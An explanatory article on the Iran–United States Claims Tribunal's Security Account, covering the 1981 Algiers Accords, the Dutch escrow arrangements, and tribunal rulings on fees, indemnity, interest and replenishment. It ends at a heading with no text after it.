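# The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal's Security Account: An Escrow That Pays Arbitral Awards

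## The 1981 settlement and why it needed a funded account

The Security Account is a fund of Iranian money in a Dutch bank. Iran and the United States set it up to pay Americans who won cases against Iran before a special tribunal in The Hague. It was part of the Algiers Accords, the settlement of 19 January 1981 that ended the Iran hostage crisis. The United States had broken off diplomatic relations with Iran in April 1980, and the two governments negotiated through Algeria.

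The account is an escrow, in which a third party holds one side's money and hands it over only when an agreed event occurs. Here the event is an award, which is a binding decision by arbitrators, often that one party must pay the other. In arbitration, the parties to a dispute choose people to decide it in place of a court and promise to accept the result.

### The freeze and the attachments

On 4 November 1979 several hundred militants overran the American embassy in Tehran and took 63 Americans hostage. They held 52 of them for 444 days. According to one account in the U.S. Department of Justice's history of the legal side of the crisis, at 4:45 a.m. on 14 November a Treasury officer read a French wire report that Iran was about to withdraw its money from American banks. By 8:00 President Carter had signed an order blocking all Iranian government property within American jurisdiction, including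 dollar deposits in the overseas branches of American banks. The department put the frozen assets at nearly $6 billion, though about $10 billion later moved under the settlement.

Before the 1979 revolution drove out the Shah, Iran had borrowed heavily from American banks and hired American contractors on a large scale. Many of these firms now sued in American courts, claiming that Iran owed them money. They also asked for attachments, which are court orders that freeze a defendant's property during a case so that a winning plaintiff has something to collect from. Claimants had filed 159 suits by 5 March 1980, and eventually filed about 400.

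These attachments gave claimants less security than they appeared to. Treasury regulations voided any unlicensed attachment of Iranian property. In November 1979 the Treasury issued a general licence that let claimants sue and attach property but barred courts from entering judgment. The Treasury also kept the right to revoke any licence at any time. Iran could also plead sovereign immunity, the rule that shields a foreign state and its property from another country's courts. Some judges found that Iran had never explicitly waived that immunity for attachments made before judgment.

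Even so, the lawsuits were a problem for the White House, because the President could no longer trade money for hostages once courts had handed it to creditors. In the summer of 1980 government lawyers asked courts to pause hundreds of cases. A federal court in California paused 20 of them, while one in New York refused to pause 96.

### What each side gave up

Serious talks began in September 1980, when American officials met an Iranian official in Bonn. Iran had four conditions: the return of the Shah's wealth, the cancellation of all claims against Iran, the release of the frozen assets and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. Cancellation would have left the American claimants with nothing from Iran. The two governments agreed to move the claims from the courts to arbitration.

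The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), usually called the General Declaration, opens with the settlement's two main principles. Under the first, the United States would restore Iran's financial position, as far as possible, to what it had been before 14 November 1979. Under the second, it would end all lawsuits in its courts by Americans against Iran and Iranian state enterprises, nullify the attachments and judgments, and forbid new suits on the same claims. Iran accepted binding arbitration of those claims.

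The numbered paragraphs that follow set out the security. The Dutch government's *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering* (1981), an exchange of notes with Washington, reproduces them in full. Under Paragraph 7, Iran left part of its own money in escrow to secure payment of the awards, $1 billion at first and never less than $500 million. In Paragraph 11, the United States promised to bar claims arising from the embassy seizure itself, so the hostages could not take their case against Iran to an American court or to the new tribunal.

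The arbitration needed money behind it because a company that won its claim might otherwise have struggled to collect. Consider a company that held an attachment on an Iranian deposit in New York in early January 1981. Under the settlement, its own government would cancel the attachment, stop the lawsuit and send the deposit abroad. If the company then won in The Hague, the Accords let it enforce an award against either government in the courts of any nation, but it would first have to find Iranian state property in a country whose judges were willing to seize it. Iran had just had its assets frozen and had good reason to keep them out of reach.

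Creditors also had little reason to trust a promise by Iran to pay the tribunal's awards unless a third party already held the cash. In May 1980 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, had ordered Iran to free the hostages. Iran had not appeared at the hearings, and it ignored the judgment.

The account replaced the attachments. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000), known as Case A28, the first $1 billion came from deposits in the American branches of American banks, from which the United States had lifted the attachments. An attachment gave one company a hold on one piece of property and favored whoever got to court first, whereas the account secured every award against Iran, including awards to claimants who had never attached anything. The United States posted no matching fund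 for awards against it, as Iran later complained in the same case.

### Dames & Moore v. Regan

Not all claimants accepted the trade. Dames & Moore, an American company whose subsidiary had carried out site studies for a planned nuclear power plant in Iran, said Iran's Atomic Energy Organization owed it about $3.4 million. It had sued in December 1979 and attached the property of several Iranian banks. After the settlement, it won its case in a federal district court and tried to collect through a sheriff's sale of Iranian property in Washington State. The district court halted the collection and lifted the attachments, citing the President's orders. In April 1981 the company sued the United States and the Secretary of the Treasury, Donald Regan, arguing that the President had no power to issue those orders.

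The U.S. Supreme Court expedited the case because Iran could treat the United States as in breach if the money had not been transferred by 19 July. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court upheld the exchange, on separate grounds for the attachments and the lawsuits.

The attachments were the easier of the two issues. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a President, in a declared emergency, "nullify" rights in foreign property and "compel" its transfer. The company had obtained its attachments under a licence that the government could revoke at any time, so it knew from the start that they were conditional. The justices also reasoned that frozen assets serve the President as a "bargaining chip", which private creditors could diminish if their attachments remained in force after he decided to trade the assets.

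The Court found no statute that authorised the President to suspend the lawsuits. The 1977 Act covers property, and a claim for breach of contract is not a transaction in Iranian property. The government also cited the Hostage Act of 1868, but that law was a response to countries that refused to recognise the citizenship of naturalised Americans. The justices relied on practice instead. Presidents had been settling citizens' claims against foreign states by executive agreement since 1799, including at least ten times since 1952, and Congress had passed laws that took the practice for granted. Congress had also held hearings on the Iranian settlement without moving to block it. The Court added that the claimants were "receiving something in return", a tribunal where they might recover money, although it warned against too much optimism about their chances.

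The tribunal mattered to the Court's reasoning on the lawsuits, but the justices wrote that the President's power to cancel the attachments did not depend on his giving claimants another forum. The security that replaced the attachments therefore came from the negotiation with Iran. American law, as the Court read it, would have let the President give up the attachments without getting anything in return.

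The Court held that a revocable attachment was not property for which the Constitution requires compensation. It declined to decide whether suspending the claims themselves might be a taking of property, and left companies free to sue the government over that in the Court of Claims. Justice Powell dissented only on the attachments. He thought the government might have taken something of value when it made them conditional, and would have let the lower court consider each claimant's facts.

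### The tribunal

The second Algerian declaration, the Claims Settlement Declaration, created the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. It has nine members. Each government appoints three, and those six agree on the other three and name one of those three as president. The president can send a case to the full tribunal or to a panel of one Iranian appointee, one American appointee and one jointly chosen member, so neither government's appointee can decide a panel case alone. The two governments split the tribunal's costs equally.

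The tribunal hears claims by American nationals against Iran and by Iranian nationals against the United States if the claims were outstanding on 19 January 1981 and arose from debts, contracts, expropriations or other measures affecting property rights. A company counts as a national if it is organised under that country's law and the country's citizens hold at least half of its capital. A respondent may bring a counterclaim arising from the same contract or event. The tribunal also hears the two governments' claims against each other over contracts for goods and services, and their disagreements about what the Accords mean. It later heard several such disagreements about the Security Account.

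Parties had six months to settle first, with one possible extension of three months. Only a government could file its nationals' claims under $250,000. All decisions and awards are "final and binding", and the Accords provide no appeal.

At Iran's insistence, the tribunal cannot hear claims under contracts that specifically reserve disputes to the Iranian courts. Dames & Moore, which took the claimants' challenge to the Supreme Court, had a contract that sent unresolved disputes to "the courts of Iran", so it had reason to worry that the tribunal would not hear its claim. President Reagan's order of February 1981 had suspended the American lawsuits without extinguishing them, so a claimant turned away for lack of jurisdiction could resume its suit in an American court, but it would no longer have its attachment and could not be paid from the Security Account.

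### The hostage escrow and the Security Account

The Accords used escrow twice, for different purposes. On 20 January 1981 the United States moved about $8 billion in Iranian gold, securities and cash from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the overseas branches of American banks to the Bank of England, where the Algerian central bank held them as escrow agent. The assets could be released under the deal only after Algeria certified that the 52 hostages had safely left Iran. Until then, either Iran or the United States could cancel the deal on 72 hours' notice, in which case the assets would return to the United States. The hostages flew out the same day, and Algeria certified their departure.

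Less than half of that money went straight to Iran. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Interlocutory Award* (1986), the Bank of England sent $3.667 billion to the Federal Reserve to pay off loans to Iran from groups of banks that included American ones. The Bank of England also kept $1.418 billion in escrow for other debts to American banks and for disputes over the interest on Iranian deposits. Subtracting both amounts from the $7.955 billion listed in the Accords leaves about $2.9 billion for Iran's central bank.

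The Security Account was funded seven months after the hostages came home in January, and with different money. On 17 August 1981, once the banks involved had signed a contract on how the account would work, the United States transferred $2.038 billion from the domestic branches of American banks to N.V. Settlement Bank of the Netherlands. That bank put $1 billion into the account and passed the rest to Iran. The $1 billion could go to a claimant only on an award of the tribunal, and whatever remained would return to Iran once the tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award against it.

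A mediator could certify the hostages' departure because it was a public event. But there were also hundreds of disputes over questions such as whether Iran had broken a construction contract and what the breach had cost. Each needed evidence, argument and somebody with authority to decide, so the release of this money had to wait for arbitrators.

In the 1986 case, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal also held that money set aside for one purpose under the Accords could not be used for another. The only exception was that the fund for other bank debts could top up the fund for the group loans. The billions reserved for the banks therefore could not replenish the Security Account if it ran short.

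### Whose idea the guarantee was

The two governments have never agreed on how the guarantee got into the settlement. The point came up at a November 1999 hearing in Case A28, a dispute over whether Iran still had to replenish the account. Behzad Nabavi, Iran's former chief negotiator, testified that the United States had not proposed the account. Iran's lawyers argued that Iran had volunteered it "to show how committed the new Islamic regime was" to meeting its obligations. William Lake, a State Department lawyer in 1981 and one of the main drafters of the Accords, testified that the United States had sought security for its claimants during the negotiations.

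Both men were recalling events almost nineteen years old on behalf of governments with a stake in the answer. Iran wanted the tribunal to read a voluntary promise narrowly, and the United States wanted it to enforce a term it had bargained for. The one useful document from the time is a letter of 21 December 1980, four weeks before the settlement, in which Iran offered the United States "an initial cash guarantee equal to one billion dollars" that would "never drop below $500 million". Among the texts the tribunal quoted, this letter is the earliest to contain both figures in Paragraph 7, which fits Nabavi's account. It also fits Lake's, because Iran could have been responding to an American demand.

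The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal called Paragraph 7 "a bargained-for provision" but found its wording clear enough not to need the negotiating history. It made no finding on who had first raised the idea. Iran's change of position somewhat supports Lake's account, since governments seldom move that far without pressure from the other side. In September 1980 Iran wanted the American claims cancelled, and by December it was offering a billion dollars to pay them.

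## Choosing the custodian and protecting the money from courts

In its letter of December 1980, Iran offered to deposit the cash guarantee "with the Algerian Government". Under Paragraph 2 of the Accords' General Declaration, however, Iran and the United States would choose a central bank acceptable to both, which would hold the money on Algerian instructions in an account in the name of Algeria's central bank. Algeria therefore controlled payments but never held the billion dollars itself.

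### Who does what

The Central Bank of Algeria is the escrow agent, so the account is in its name and it tells the bank holding the money when to pay. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Case A/1* (1982), a decision on several disputes about the account, the escrow agent may not act outside its written instructions.

N.V. Settlement Bank of the Netherlands, a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, holds the money as depositary. The central bank manages the subsidiary and needed permission to set it up, which a royal decree in the Staatsblad, the Dutch official gazette, granted (*Besluit van 9 juli 1981, houdende goedkeuring van uitbreiding van de werkzaamheden*, 1981). The Settlement Bank only looks after the account, so the billion dollars never mixed with the central bank's own reserves and debts.

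Each government also has its own bank in the arrangement. Bank Markazi, Iran's central bank, must make any new deposits needed to keep the account at its minimum. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York acts as fiscal agent of the United States, handling financial transactions on the government's behalf. A Treasury regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Direction for establishing an escrow agreement*, "licensed, authorized, directed and compelled" it to sign. Both banks are parties to the Technical Agreement, the contract on how the account operates. The other two parties are the Central Bank of Algeria and the Settlement Bank.

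Dividing the work this way made it hard for anyone to misuse the money. Paying someone who had no award would have required the Algerian central bank to give an improper instruction and the Dutch bank to obey it. Neither Iran nor the United States could take the money back by giving an order to its own bank, because neither country's bank held the cash.

Dividing control between the Algerian and Dutch banks gives less protection against a custodian that does nothing. Both must act for a payment to go through, so either could block it.

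The choice of the Dutch central bank has worked well. According to a document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the bank served as intermediary again when the United States agreed in 2016 to pay Iran $1.7 billion to settle a case before the tribunal.

### Why a 30-day task took seven months

The General Declaration gave the parties 30 days, until 18 February 1981, to conclude the arrangements for the account. It gave the United States until 19 July to transfer the Iranian deposits held in American branches. The four banks signed the Technical Agreement on 17 August, six months after the first deadline and a month after the second.

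The United States caused part of the delay. President Reagan took office the day after the two governments concluded the Accords, and his order confirming that the United States would carry them out is dated 24 February, after the 30 days had run out.

The search for a custodian also started late. In *Overeenkomsten met de Verenigde Staten van Amerika, Algerije en Iran*, the Dutch foreign minister, van Agt (1982), told his parliament that nobody had approached the Netherlands until May 1981. The January agreements with the Bank of England had allowed for the Security Account to be held there temporarily if necessary, but it never was. On 25 June the Dutch justice minister proposed a decree to protect the money. The Netherlands exchanged treaty notes with the United States on 10 July and completed an exchange with Algeria on 13 July. Van Agt wrote that negotiators had agreed on the texts only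 a few days before the July deadline, which left no time to ask parliament first.

Parliament approved the American treaty on 29 October 1982, according to the Tractatenblad (1982), the Dutch treaty series. The deadline for members to demand an explicit vote had passed the day before, so the approval seems to have been tacit. By then the money had been in the Netherlands for 14 months.

American litigation had been another obstacle until July. In a report to Congress published by the Reagan Library (1981), President Reagan wrote that the Supreme Court ruled on 2 July and that American banks and other holders sent more than $2 billion to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in the middle of the month. The money was ready on time, but there was no account to receive it. Reagan blamed the final month of delay on the account arrangements and dated the transfer to 18 August, the day after the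 signing.

What the negotiators were still arguing about in that last month is fairly clear from the questions they failed to settle. Reagan listed four:

- who gets the interest on the account
- who compensates the Dutch banks if somebody sues them over it
- who pays the Settlement Bank's fees
- whether the account can pay settlements that claimants reach directly with Iran

The two sides were still exchanging proposals on the interest in August. In the end they signed and left all four questions to the tribunal. The Technical Agreement has a placeholder for the fees, under which each side's bank pays half, or whatever share the tribunal decides.

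### The Dutch treaties

Moving the money to Amsterdam created a new risk that creditors would ask Dutch courts to seize it. American claimants had just lost their attachments at home, and Iran presumably had other creditors who might also pursue the billion dollars. The Netherlands addressed this risk in separate agreements with the United States, Algeria and Iran. Each was an exchange of notes, in which one government proposes a text by letter and the other accepts it in reply.

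The Dutch government's agreement with the United States has eight articles. Article 1 records the choice of the Dutch central bank and bases its immunity from lawsuits on the "international and public nature" of the task. Article 2 opens the account in the Algerian central bank's name, solely to secure and pay claims in accordance with the tribunal's awards. Articles 3 and 4 leave the rules on payment and closure to the Technical Agreement and make the Settlement Bank answerable to the Algerian central bank and the other signatories.

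Articles 5 through 8 protect the account and the banks that run it from Iran's creditors. Article 5 makes the funds immune from attachment, including any that the Settlement Bank has placed with other banks, so a creditor cannot have a court seize them. A creditor could instead sue the Dutch banks for damages and try to collect from their own assets. Article 6 therefore gives both banks immunity from claims about the presence of the money in the Netherlands, their help in setting up the account, and anything they do or fail to do in running it. If a creditor wins such a suit in another country, Article 7 bars the Netherlands and the United States from enforcing the judgment. Under Article 8, a bank does not lose its immunity by appearing in court to claim it.

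The agreement with Iran followed on 13 August, four days before the banks signed. It mostly repeats the American text but differs on several points.

| Subject | Agreement with the United States | Agreement with Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Where the money may go | Not in the United States or Iran | As the Technical Agreement provides |
| Protection of the funds | Immune from attachment | Immune from attachment, enforcement of judgments and writs of execution |
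| Direct settlements | No clause | The account may pay them if both governments agree or the tribunal so decides |
| Carrying out the immunities | No clause | Each government is responsible in its own country |

The Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation and treaties, noted on 10 August 1982 that two treaties about the account differed in their clauses on investment and settlements (Raad van State, 1982). It asked what the differences meant for the Dutch central bank. Van Agt replied that they meant little. He said that the settlement clause only recorded Iran's position in a dispute that the tribunal was to decide, and that both treaties limited the countries where the money could be invested, one directly and the other by reference to the Technical Agreement.

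His answer on investment is convincing for the bank's daily work, since the same contract bound it either way. But the four banks could amend that contract among themselves, whereas the American text would still bar an investment in New York or Tehran until the United States and the Netherlands changed it. The bar presumably protected both sides, because the United States could have imposed another freeze on a deposit in New York, and Iran could have seized one in Tehran.

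The Council of State did not raise the difference in how the two texts protect the funds. The American text names only attachment, not writs of execution, which take property after a judgment. This made little difference in the Netherlands, because the justice ministry read the American text as also ruling out the enforcement of any judgment against the funds, foreign or Dutch. The Iranian treaty's wider wording did not bind American courts, since the United States was not a party to it, but the ban on investing in the United States made this less important.

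Both agreements have a larger gap, because they bind only the states that signed them and the Settlement Bank could place the money with other banks. If the bank had put a deposit in London, neither agreement would have obliged an English court to leave the money alone.

The Dutch central bank appears to have feared something similar for its own assets. Reagan told Congress that the United States had agreed to lend it up to $500 million in "special liquidity support" if lawsuits over the account impaired its ability to defend the guilder, the Dutch currency at the time. Central banks defend their currencies by selling foreign reserves, so a freeze on the bank's reserves by a court in a country outside the treaties could have made the guilder harder to defend.

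The Dutch government's agreement with Algeria gives Algeria's central bank its own immunity in the Netherlands from claims about the money's presence there and about the bank's work as escrow agent. If the bank starts or joins a case in a Dutch court, however, it accepts that court's authority for the case, and its opponent can bring a related counterclaim.

### Stopping a seizure at the bailiff

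A treaty immunity is normally a defence that a bank raises after being sued, but the Dutch also tried to stop cases before they began. In the Netherlands a bailiff delivers the documents that start a lawsuit or attach property, and must normally do so for anyone who asks. The Staatsblad's *Besluit van 13 juli 1981, houdende een verbod aan de deurwaarders* (1981), a royal decree, ordered all bailiffs to refuse documents that attached the Security Account's funds or brought immune claims against either Dutch bank. It also freed bailiffs from liability for refusing.

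The order went to every bailiff because a creditor could pick any of them, and the justice minister had no way of knowing which one to warn. Dutch rules already let him tell an individual bailiff that a document would breach the country's international obligations, but it was unclear whether he could warn all bailiffs at once. The government settled the question by decree.

The decree covers only claims from which the banks are immune, and the limits of that immunity depended partly on the Technical Agreement. The justice minister admitted in his explanatory note that he did not yet know what that agreement contained, and it was still unsigned in July 1981. A further decree, the Staatsblad's *Besluit van 28 oktober 1981, houdende een verbod aan de deurwaarders* (1981), extended the ban to claims against the Central Bank of Algeria. The July decree had not covered them because the Algerian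 treaty took effect on the day the Queen signed it.

Neither the decrees nor van Agt's note to parliament in September 1982 mentions a creditor who tried to seize the account. The July decree was a precaution, issued when, in the minister's words, there were "possibly" no requests to bailiffs yet. When the tribunal ruled in August 1982 on compensating the Dutch banks for losses, it treated such losses as a future possibility. This evidence covers only the account's first year, and it doesn't show whether the protection discouraged creditors or had simply not been tested yet.

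### Who may sue the custodians, and where

The treaties excluded outsiders to the arrangement, but the four banks also needed a way to enforce the contract against one another. Article 18(b) of the Technical Agreement, which the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal quoted in full in Case A28, provides one. If the parties cannot resolve a dispute amicably, any of them may take it to a court in Amsterdam, to a court in another country where the defendant has a permanent business establishment, or to the tribunal. They waive their immunity only for these cases.

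Anyone who sues the Settlement Bank must do so in Amsterdam. Neither the Settlement Bank nor the Central Bank of Algeria is bound by a tribunal decision "which adversely affects its rights or privileges under this Agreement".

If the Settlement Bank paid an award twice by mistake, Bank Markazi could sue it in Amsterdam, but not before the tribunal or in a Tehran court. An American company that thought the Settlement Bank had paid it too little could not sue under Article 18(b), because it never signed the agreement. If the treaty immunity applied, a Dutch bailiff would also have to refuse to serve the company's papers. If the Algerian central bank refused to order a payment, the New York bank could go to the tribunal. But the Algerian bank could disregard a ruling that reduced its contractual rights, so a Dutch court would be the safer choice.

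The custodians had good reason to want these terms. Algeria and the Netherlands have no say in who sits on the tribunal, and without the exception, Iran and the United States could have used the tribunal to change the duties of a bank that had agreed to do them a favour. As a result, the tribunal can tell Iran and the United States what the Accords require of the account, but it cannot always make the banks that run the account comply.

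Whether the Technical Agreement binds the two governments remains unsettled. In Case A28 Iran argued that it binds only the four banks that signed it, and that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York therefore had no standing to bring a claim before the tribunal. Iran also argued that the Bank had skipped the negotiations that Article 18(b) requires. The United States replied that both governments had known of the clause and consented to it. The tribunal did not decide the question, because it could resolve the case on Paragraph 7 alone. Iran had taken a different position in 1982, when it wanted the United States to pay the account's costs and described the banking agreements as inseparable parts of the Accords.

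### Paying the depositary

The Settlement Bank charges a fee of $150,000 a month, or $1.8 million a year, which was 0.18% of the account's original $1 billion. It may not keep any of the account's earnings, so it gains nothing by taking risks with the deposits. The size of the fee was never disputed, but in Case A1 the Tribunal had to decide who should pay it.

Iran wanted the United States to pay all of the Security Account's fees. It argued mainly that the United States had promised to cover the Bank of England's costs for the hostage escrow, and that moving the Security Account to another bank did not change that obligation. Iran also argued that it got no benefit from an account that existed only to pay Americans, that it was already losing the use of a great deal of its own money, and that it had never promised to pay the fees.

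The United States wanted Iran to pay at least half the cost of managing the account. It argued that managing a billion dollars costs money wherever it is kept, and that the owner normally pays. It added that the account gave Iran an efficient way to pay its debts, and that the two governments already split the tribunal's own expenses equally.

On 3 August 1982 the tribunal ordered Iran and the United States to split the account's costs equally. It found that the American promise to the Bank of England was not evidence of who should pay for the Dutch account. Only the United States could have made that promise, because Iran was not a party to the British arrangement, and the Security Account had never been in London. The tribunal reasoned that it and the account were parts of a single mechanism for resolving claims, so it made sense to divide the account's costs equally, as the Accords did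 with the tribunal's own. The Technical Agreement already required the two sides' banks to share the cost of valuing any securities in the account.

Iran claimed that it got nothing from the account. The tribunal answered that the money paid Iran's debts and that the income would eventually benefit Iran. But it found this line of argument unhelpful, because the account was one part of a package that both governments must have thought worth accepting.

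The ruling changed nothing in practice because the Technical Agreement had already split the fee equally pending the decision. The New York bank paid its $75,000 a month on demand. Iran's $75,000 was deducted from the interest on the account before that interest moved to a separate sub-account, where the tribunal ordered it to stay. The Settlement Bank therefore did not need a monthly payment from Bank Markazi, which was useful when Iran was contesting the fee.

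### Who bears the risk of a lawsuit

The Dutch banks also wanted an indemnity, a promise of compensation for any losses that the account might cause them. Iran argued that the United States alone should give it, for much the same reasons as with the fees. The United States proposed that both governments be liable "jointly and severally", so that a bank could recover its full loss from either one. It also wanted the government that paid to be able to recover up to the full amount from the other, according to fault. Otherwise, it said, each country would have to pay for what the other had done. Iran objected that deciding who was more at fault was inconsistent with the agreements between them.

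The tribunal made both governments jointly and severally liable to protect the banks. If a lawsuit cost the Settlement Bank $10 million, the bank could recover the full amount from the United States, which would then have to pursue Iran for its share. The bank therefore never had to collect from the less willing government. The United States carried the risk that Iran would not pay.

The tribunal declined to say how the governments would divide such a bill. It called the question premature and postponed it until one of the banks suffered a loss.

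## Funding the account and setting its size

Paragraph 7 of the General Declaration sets the formula for funding the Security Account. As Iranian deposits arrived from the domestic branches of American banks, half of each payment went into the account and half to Iran, until the account held $1 billion. All later payments went to Iran. If awards drew the balance below $500 million, Iran had to "promptly make new deposits" to restore it to that level. This duty lasted until the tribunal president's final certification.

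Under this formula the account could reach $1 billion only if at least $2 billion arrived. If the banks had sent $1.6 billion, the account would have received $800 million, and Paragraph 7 has no clause requiring Iran to supply the other $200 million. The $2.038 billion that arrived in August 1981 was slightly more than enough to fill the account.

The Technical Agreement divides the Security Account into three accounts. Account A received the incoming deposits, Account B holds the principal, and Account C collects the interest on Account B. Its Article 1(d), which the Tribunal quoted in Case A28, applies the $500 million minimum to Account B alone, so interest in Account C does not count towards it.

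### A billion dollars against the claims

At first, the account covered only part of what Americans were claiming. Richard Mosk, an American appointee to the tribunal, wrote in his concurring opinion in Case A28 (Mosk, 2000) that the claims "far exceeded" $1 billion when the account opened and for years afterwards, which left the claimants "undersecured".

Presidents' six-monthly reports to Congress on the Iranian emergency give some idea of how many claims there were. President George H. W. Bush (1990), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on the National Emergency*, put the number of small claims (under $250,000) at 2,795. He also wrote that more than 80% of the larger claims by Americans other than banks were finished and that 133 remained, so there must have been at least 665 such claims in total.

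The value of the claims was much harder to know in advance. The small claims could in theory have added up to almost $700 million. In May 1990 the two governments settled them, along with American government claims over development loans, for $105 million, of which only $50 million was for the small claimants. But the oil company Amoco settled two cases against Iran's national oil company for $600 million, more than half of what the account had held when it opened.

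By March 2001 the account had paid American claimants $2.516 billion (U.S. House of Representatives, 2001), far more than its original deposit. Even if someone in 1981 had known what the tribunal would award, setting aside the full amount would have taken more than the entire $2.038 billion, leaving none for Iran.

### Full cover, a shrinking guarantee or a fixed minimum

Iran's letter of December 1980 had offered both figures in Paragraph 7 but also allowed "any other guarantee acceptable to the Central Bank of Algeria". The passage the tribunal quoted from the letter gives no calculation for either figure. In Case A28, the two governments argued over whether Iran was in effect asking for a different kind of guarantee.

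An account large enough to cover every claim would have protected claimants best, because the money would not have run out before the last cases were decided. But to set its size, someone would have had to value hundreds of untried claims. If the governments had used the amounts claimed, inflated claims would have tied up Iranian money for years.

A guarantee that shrank as the tribunal resolved claims would have been cheaper for Iran. Iran argued in Case A28 that other states that had posted security were allowed to reduce it gradually as they met their obligations. The tribunal answered that the governments could have written such a guarantee into the Accords but had not. It also doubted that anyone could base the guarantee's size on the remaining claims. The account's balance was easy to check, but no one could properly establish the most Iran might still have to pay without deciding the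 cases.

Mosk likewise thought a fixed figure made sense, because the parties were then arguing about whether the remaining claims came to more than $500 million. The total value of claims could also rise, because the account in theory secured disputes between the governments that either might still bring.

Tying the guarantee to the number of open cases would have spared the governments from valuing claims, but it would have released much of the money before the largest claims were resolved. Bush reported in 1990 that these claims had been the slowest because they were so complex. If the guarantee had shrunk in proportion to the number of large claims, four-fifths of it would have been gone by the time of the Amoco settlement.

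The fixed minimum worked because the tribunal decided cases over many years, so the account never had to pay everyone at once. Iran did not have to replace the first $500 million paid out. After that, it was in effect paying awards as they fell due, with another $500 million held as collateral. Claimants had too little security early on and could expect to have more than they needed near the end. Mosk did not find this odd, since many ordinary secured loans end up with collateral worth more than the remaining debt.

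A fixed minimum is weak because it relies on the debtor to keep paying. According to Mosk, American claims worth more than $1.5 billion were outstanding when Iran stopped replenishing the account in 1992. Even the full $500 million minimum would have covered less than a third of them.

### Who gets the interest

Paragraph 7 calls for an "interest-bearing" account but has no rule on who receives the interest. By September 1992 the interest came to about $877 million after deducting Iran's share of the bank's fee, almost as much as the original deposit. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal had decided ten years earlier, in Case A1, what should happen to the interest.

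Iran wanted all the interest as it accrued. It argued that the funds were Iranian property and that whatever remained would go back to Iran anyway. It also argued that adding interest would push the account above $1 billion before it paid any awards, and that Iran, as a sovereign state, had never agreed to tie up more than that. Iran pointed out that American negotiators had offered in August 1981 to let it have the interest. According to the United States in Case A28, Iran repeatedly assured the tribunal that the account did not need the interest because Iran had promised to replenish it.

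The United States wanted the interest to stay in the account and secure awards, like the principal. It read the $1 billion as a limit on the initial deposit only, and argued that banks normally credit interest to the account that earns it. It also argued that only the Central Bank of Algeria, as the account holder, could order a payment of interest, and that the agreements did not authorise it to pay Iran. The United States considered the term "Iranian property" misleading because Iran had a right only to what was left after the awards, and American claimants had held attachments on its assets before the account existed.

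The tribunal did not think the wording of Paragraph 7 settled the question in either side's favor, so it also considered the governments' shared intention, banking practice and the purpose of the agreements. The 1969 Vienna Convention, the main treaty on interpreting treaties, allowed this.

The tribunal found no shared intention about interest. It refused to consider the American offer of August 1981 because a court cannot hold a party to a confidential settlement offer. Iran had countered the statements that the United States made after the signing. The drafters had been precise about other technical points, so the tribunal took their silence on interest to mean that they had never agreed about it. Banking practice was little help either, because parties to an escrow usually specify in writing who gets the interest.

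The tribunal then considered the purpose of the Accords. It thought they struck a careful balance between Iran's rights in its assets and the hold Americans had had on them through the freeze and the attachments. To avoid favouring either side, it left the interest in Account C, where the Settlement Bank was already putting it. The money would stay there, earning interest of its own, until the governments agreed otherwise or Iran received what remained of the Security Account. In the meantime, Iran could use it to replenish Account B without American consent, since the money would help to pay American claimants.

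The tribunal also answered Iran's argument about sovereignty, writing that reading a treaty narrowly to protect one state takes a benefit away from the other. It added that Iran lost little by the ruling, because Iran could use the interest for replenishment and would eventually get back whatever was left.

This was more a compromise than a reading of the text, since it kept an arrangement the banks had adopted while the question was still open. The tribunal's president, Gunnar Lagergren, dissented on the interest. The three American appointees, George Aldrich, Howard Holtzmann and Mosk, wrote a separate opinion. The American Society of International Law printed that opinion and Lagergren's dissent alongside the tribunal's *Decision with Regard to Issues Arising in Connection with the Establishment* (1983).

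Because the president opposed the ruling, it needed the votes of five of the other eight members. The Americans seem to have joined partly for that reason. A member's opinion in a later dispute, Case A11, cites the Americans' opinion as a precedent for joining a decision "in order to form a majority" despite disagreeing with some of it (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 2020).

The notes to the two opinions cite authorities that support different conclusions. In one, the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that interest on a deposited fund usually goes to whoever will ultimately own the principal. That rule doesn't settle the matter here, because nobody could know in 1982 how much of the principal would go to American claimants and how much would return to Iran. In another, the International Court of Justice read a treaty more flexibly than either party had proposed, much as the tribunal did with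 the interest.

### What the ruling changed

Suppose Account B holds $1,000 million and Account C holds $120 million. Awards of $560 million reduce Account B to $440 million, so Iran moves $60 million from Account C to restore the $500 million minimum. A further award of $150 million reduces Account B to $350 million. Iran then moves the last $60 million from Account C and must add $90 million of new money to restore the minimum again.

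If Iran had won the argument in Case A1, it would already have received the $120 million in interest, but would have had to pay in $210 million from other funds. If the United States had won, Account B would have started at $1,120 million. The first set of awards would have reduced it to $560 million, still without needing a refill, and the second to $410 million. Iran would then have owed $90 million, the same as under the actual ruling.

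The American proposal and the ruling cost Iran the same as long as it keeps its promise to replenish the Security Account. The difference matters if Iran stops, because under the ruling the interest reaches Account B only when Iran moves it. In March 2001, more than eight years after Iran had stopped replenishing, the interest account held $45.7 million, according to the House document, while the Security Account had fallen to $93.2 million.

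### In what sense the money was Iran's

In Case A1 the tribunal called Iran the "owner" of the funds, in quotation marks. In Case A28 it dropped the quotation marks and wrote that all the money in the account belonged to Iran. As owner, Iran was entitled to the remainder and the interest at the end, but until then it could not withdraw the money or spend it on anything except awards.

The United States changed its position on who owned the account when its interests changed. In 1982 it objected to calling the money Iranian. By Case A28 it wanted permission to pay awards it owed Iran into the account, and it argued that this would count as paying Iran because Iran owned the account.

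The two governments had already done something similar by agreement. Bush (1992) told Congress in *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency* that the United States had put $18 million into the account in December 1991 as part of a $278 million settlement with Iran. The $18 million counted as paid to Iran, although Iran could not spend it freely.

### Where the refills came from

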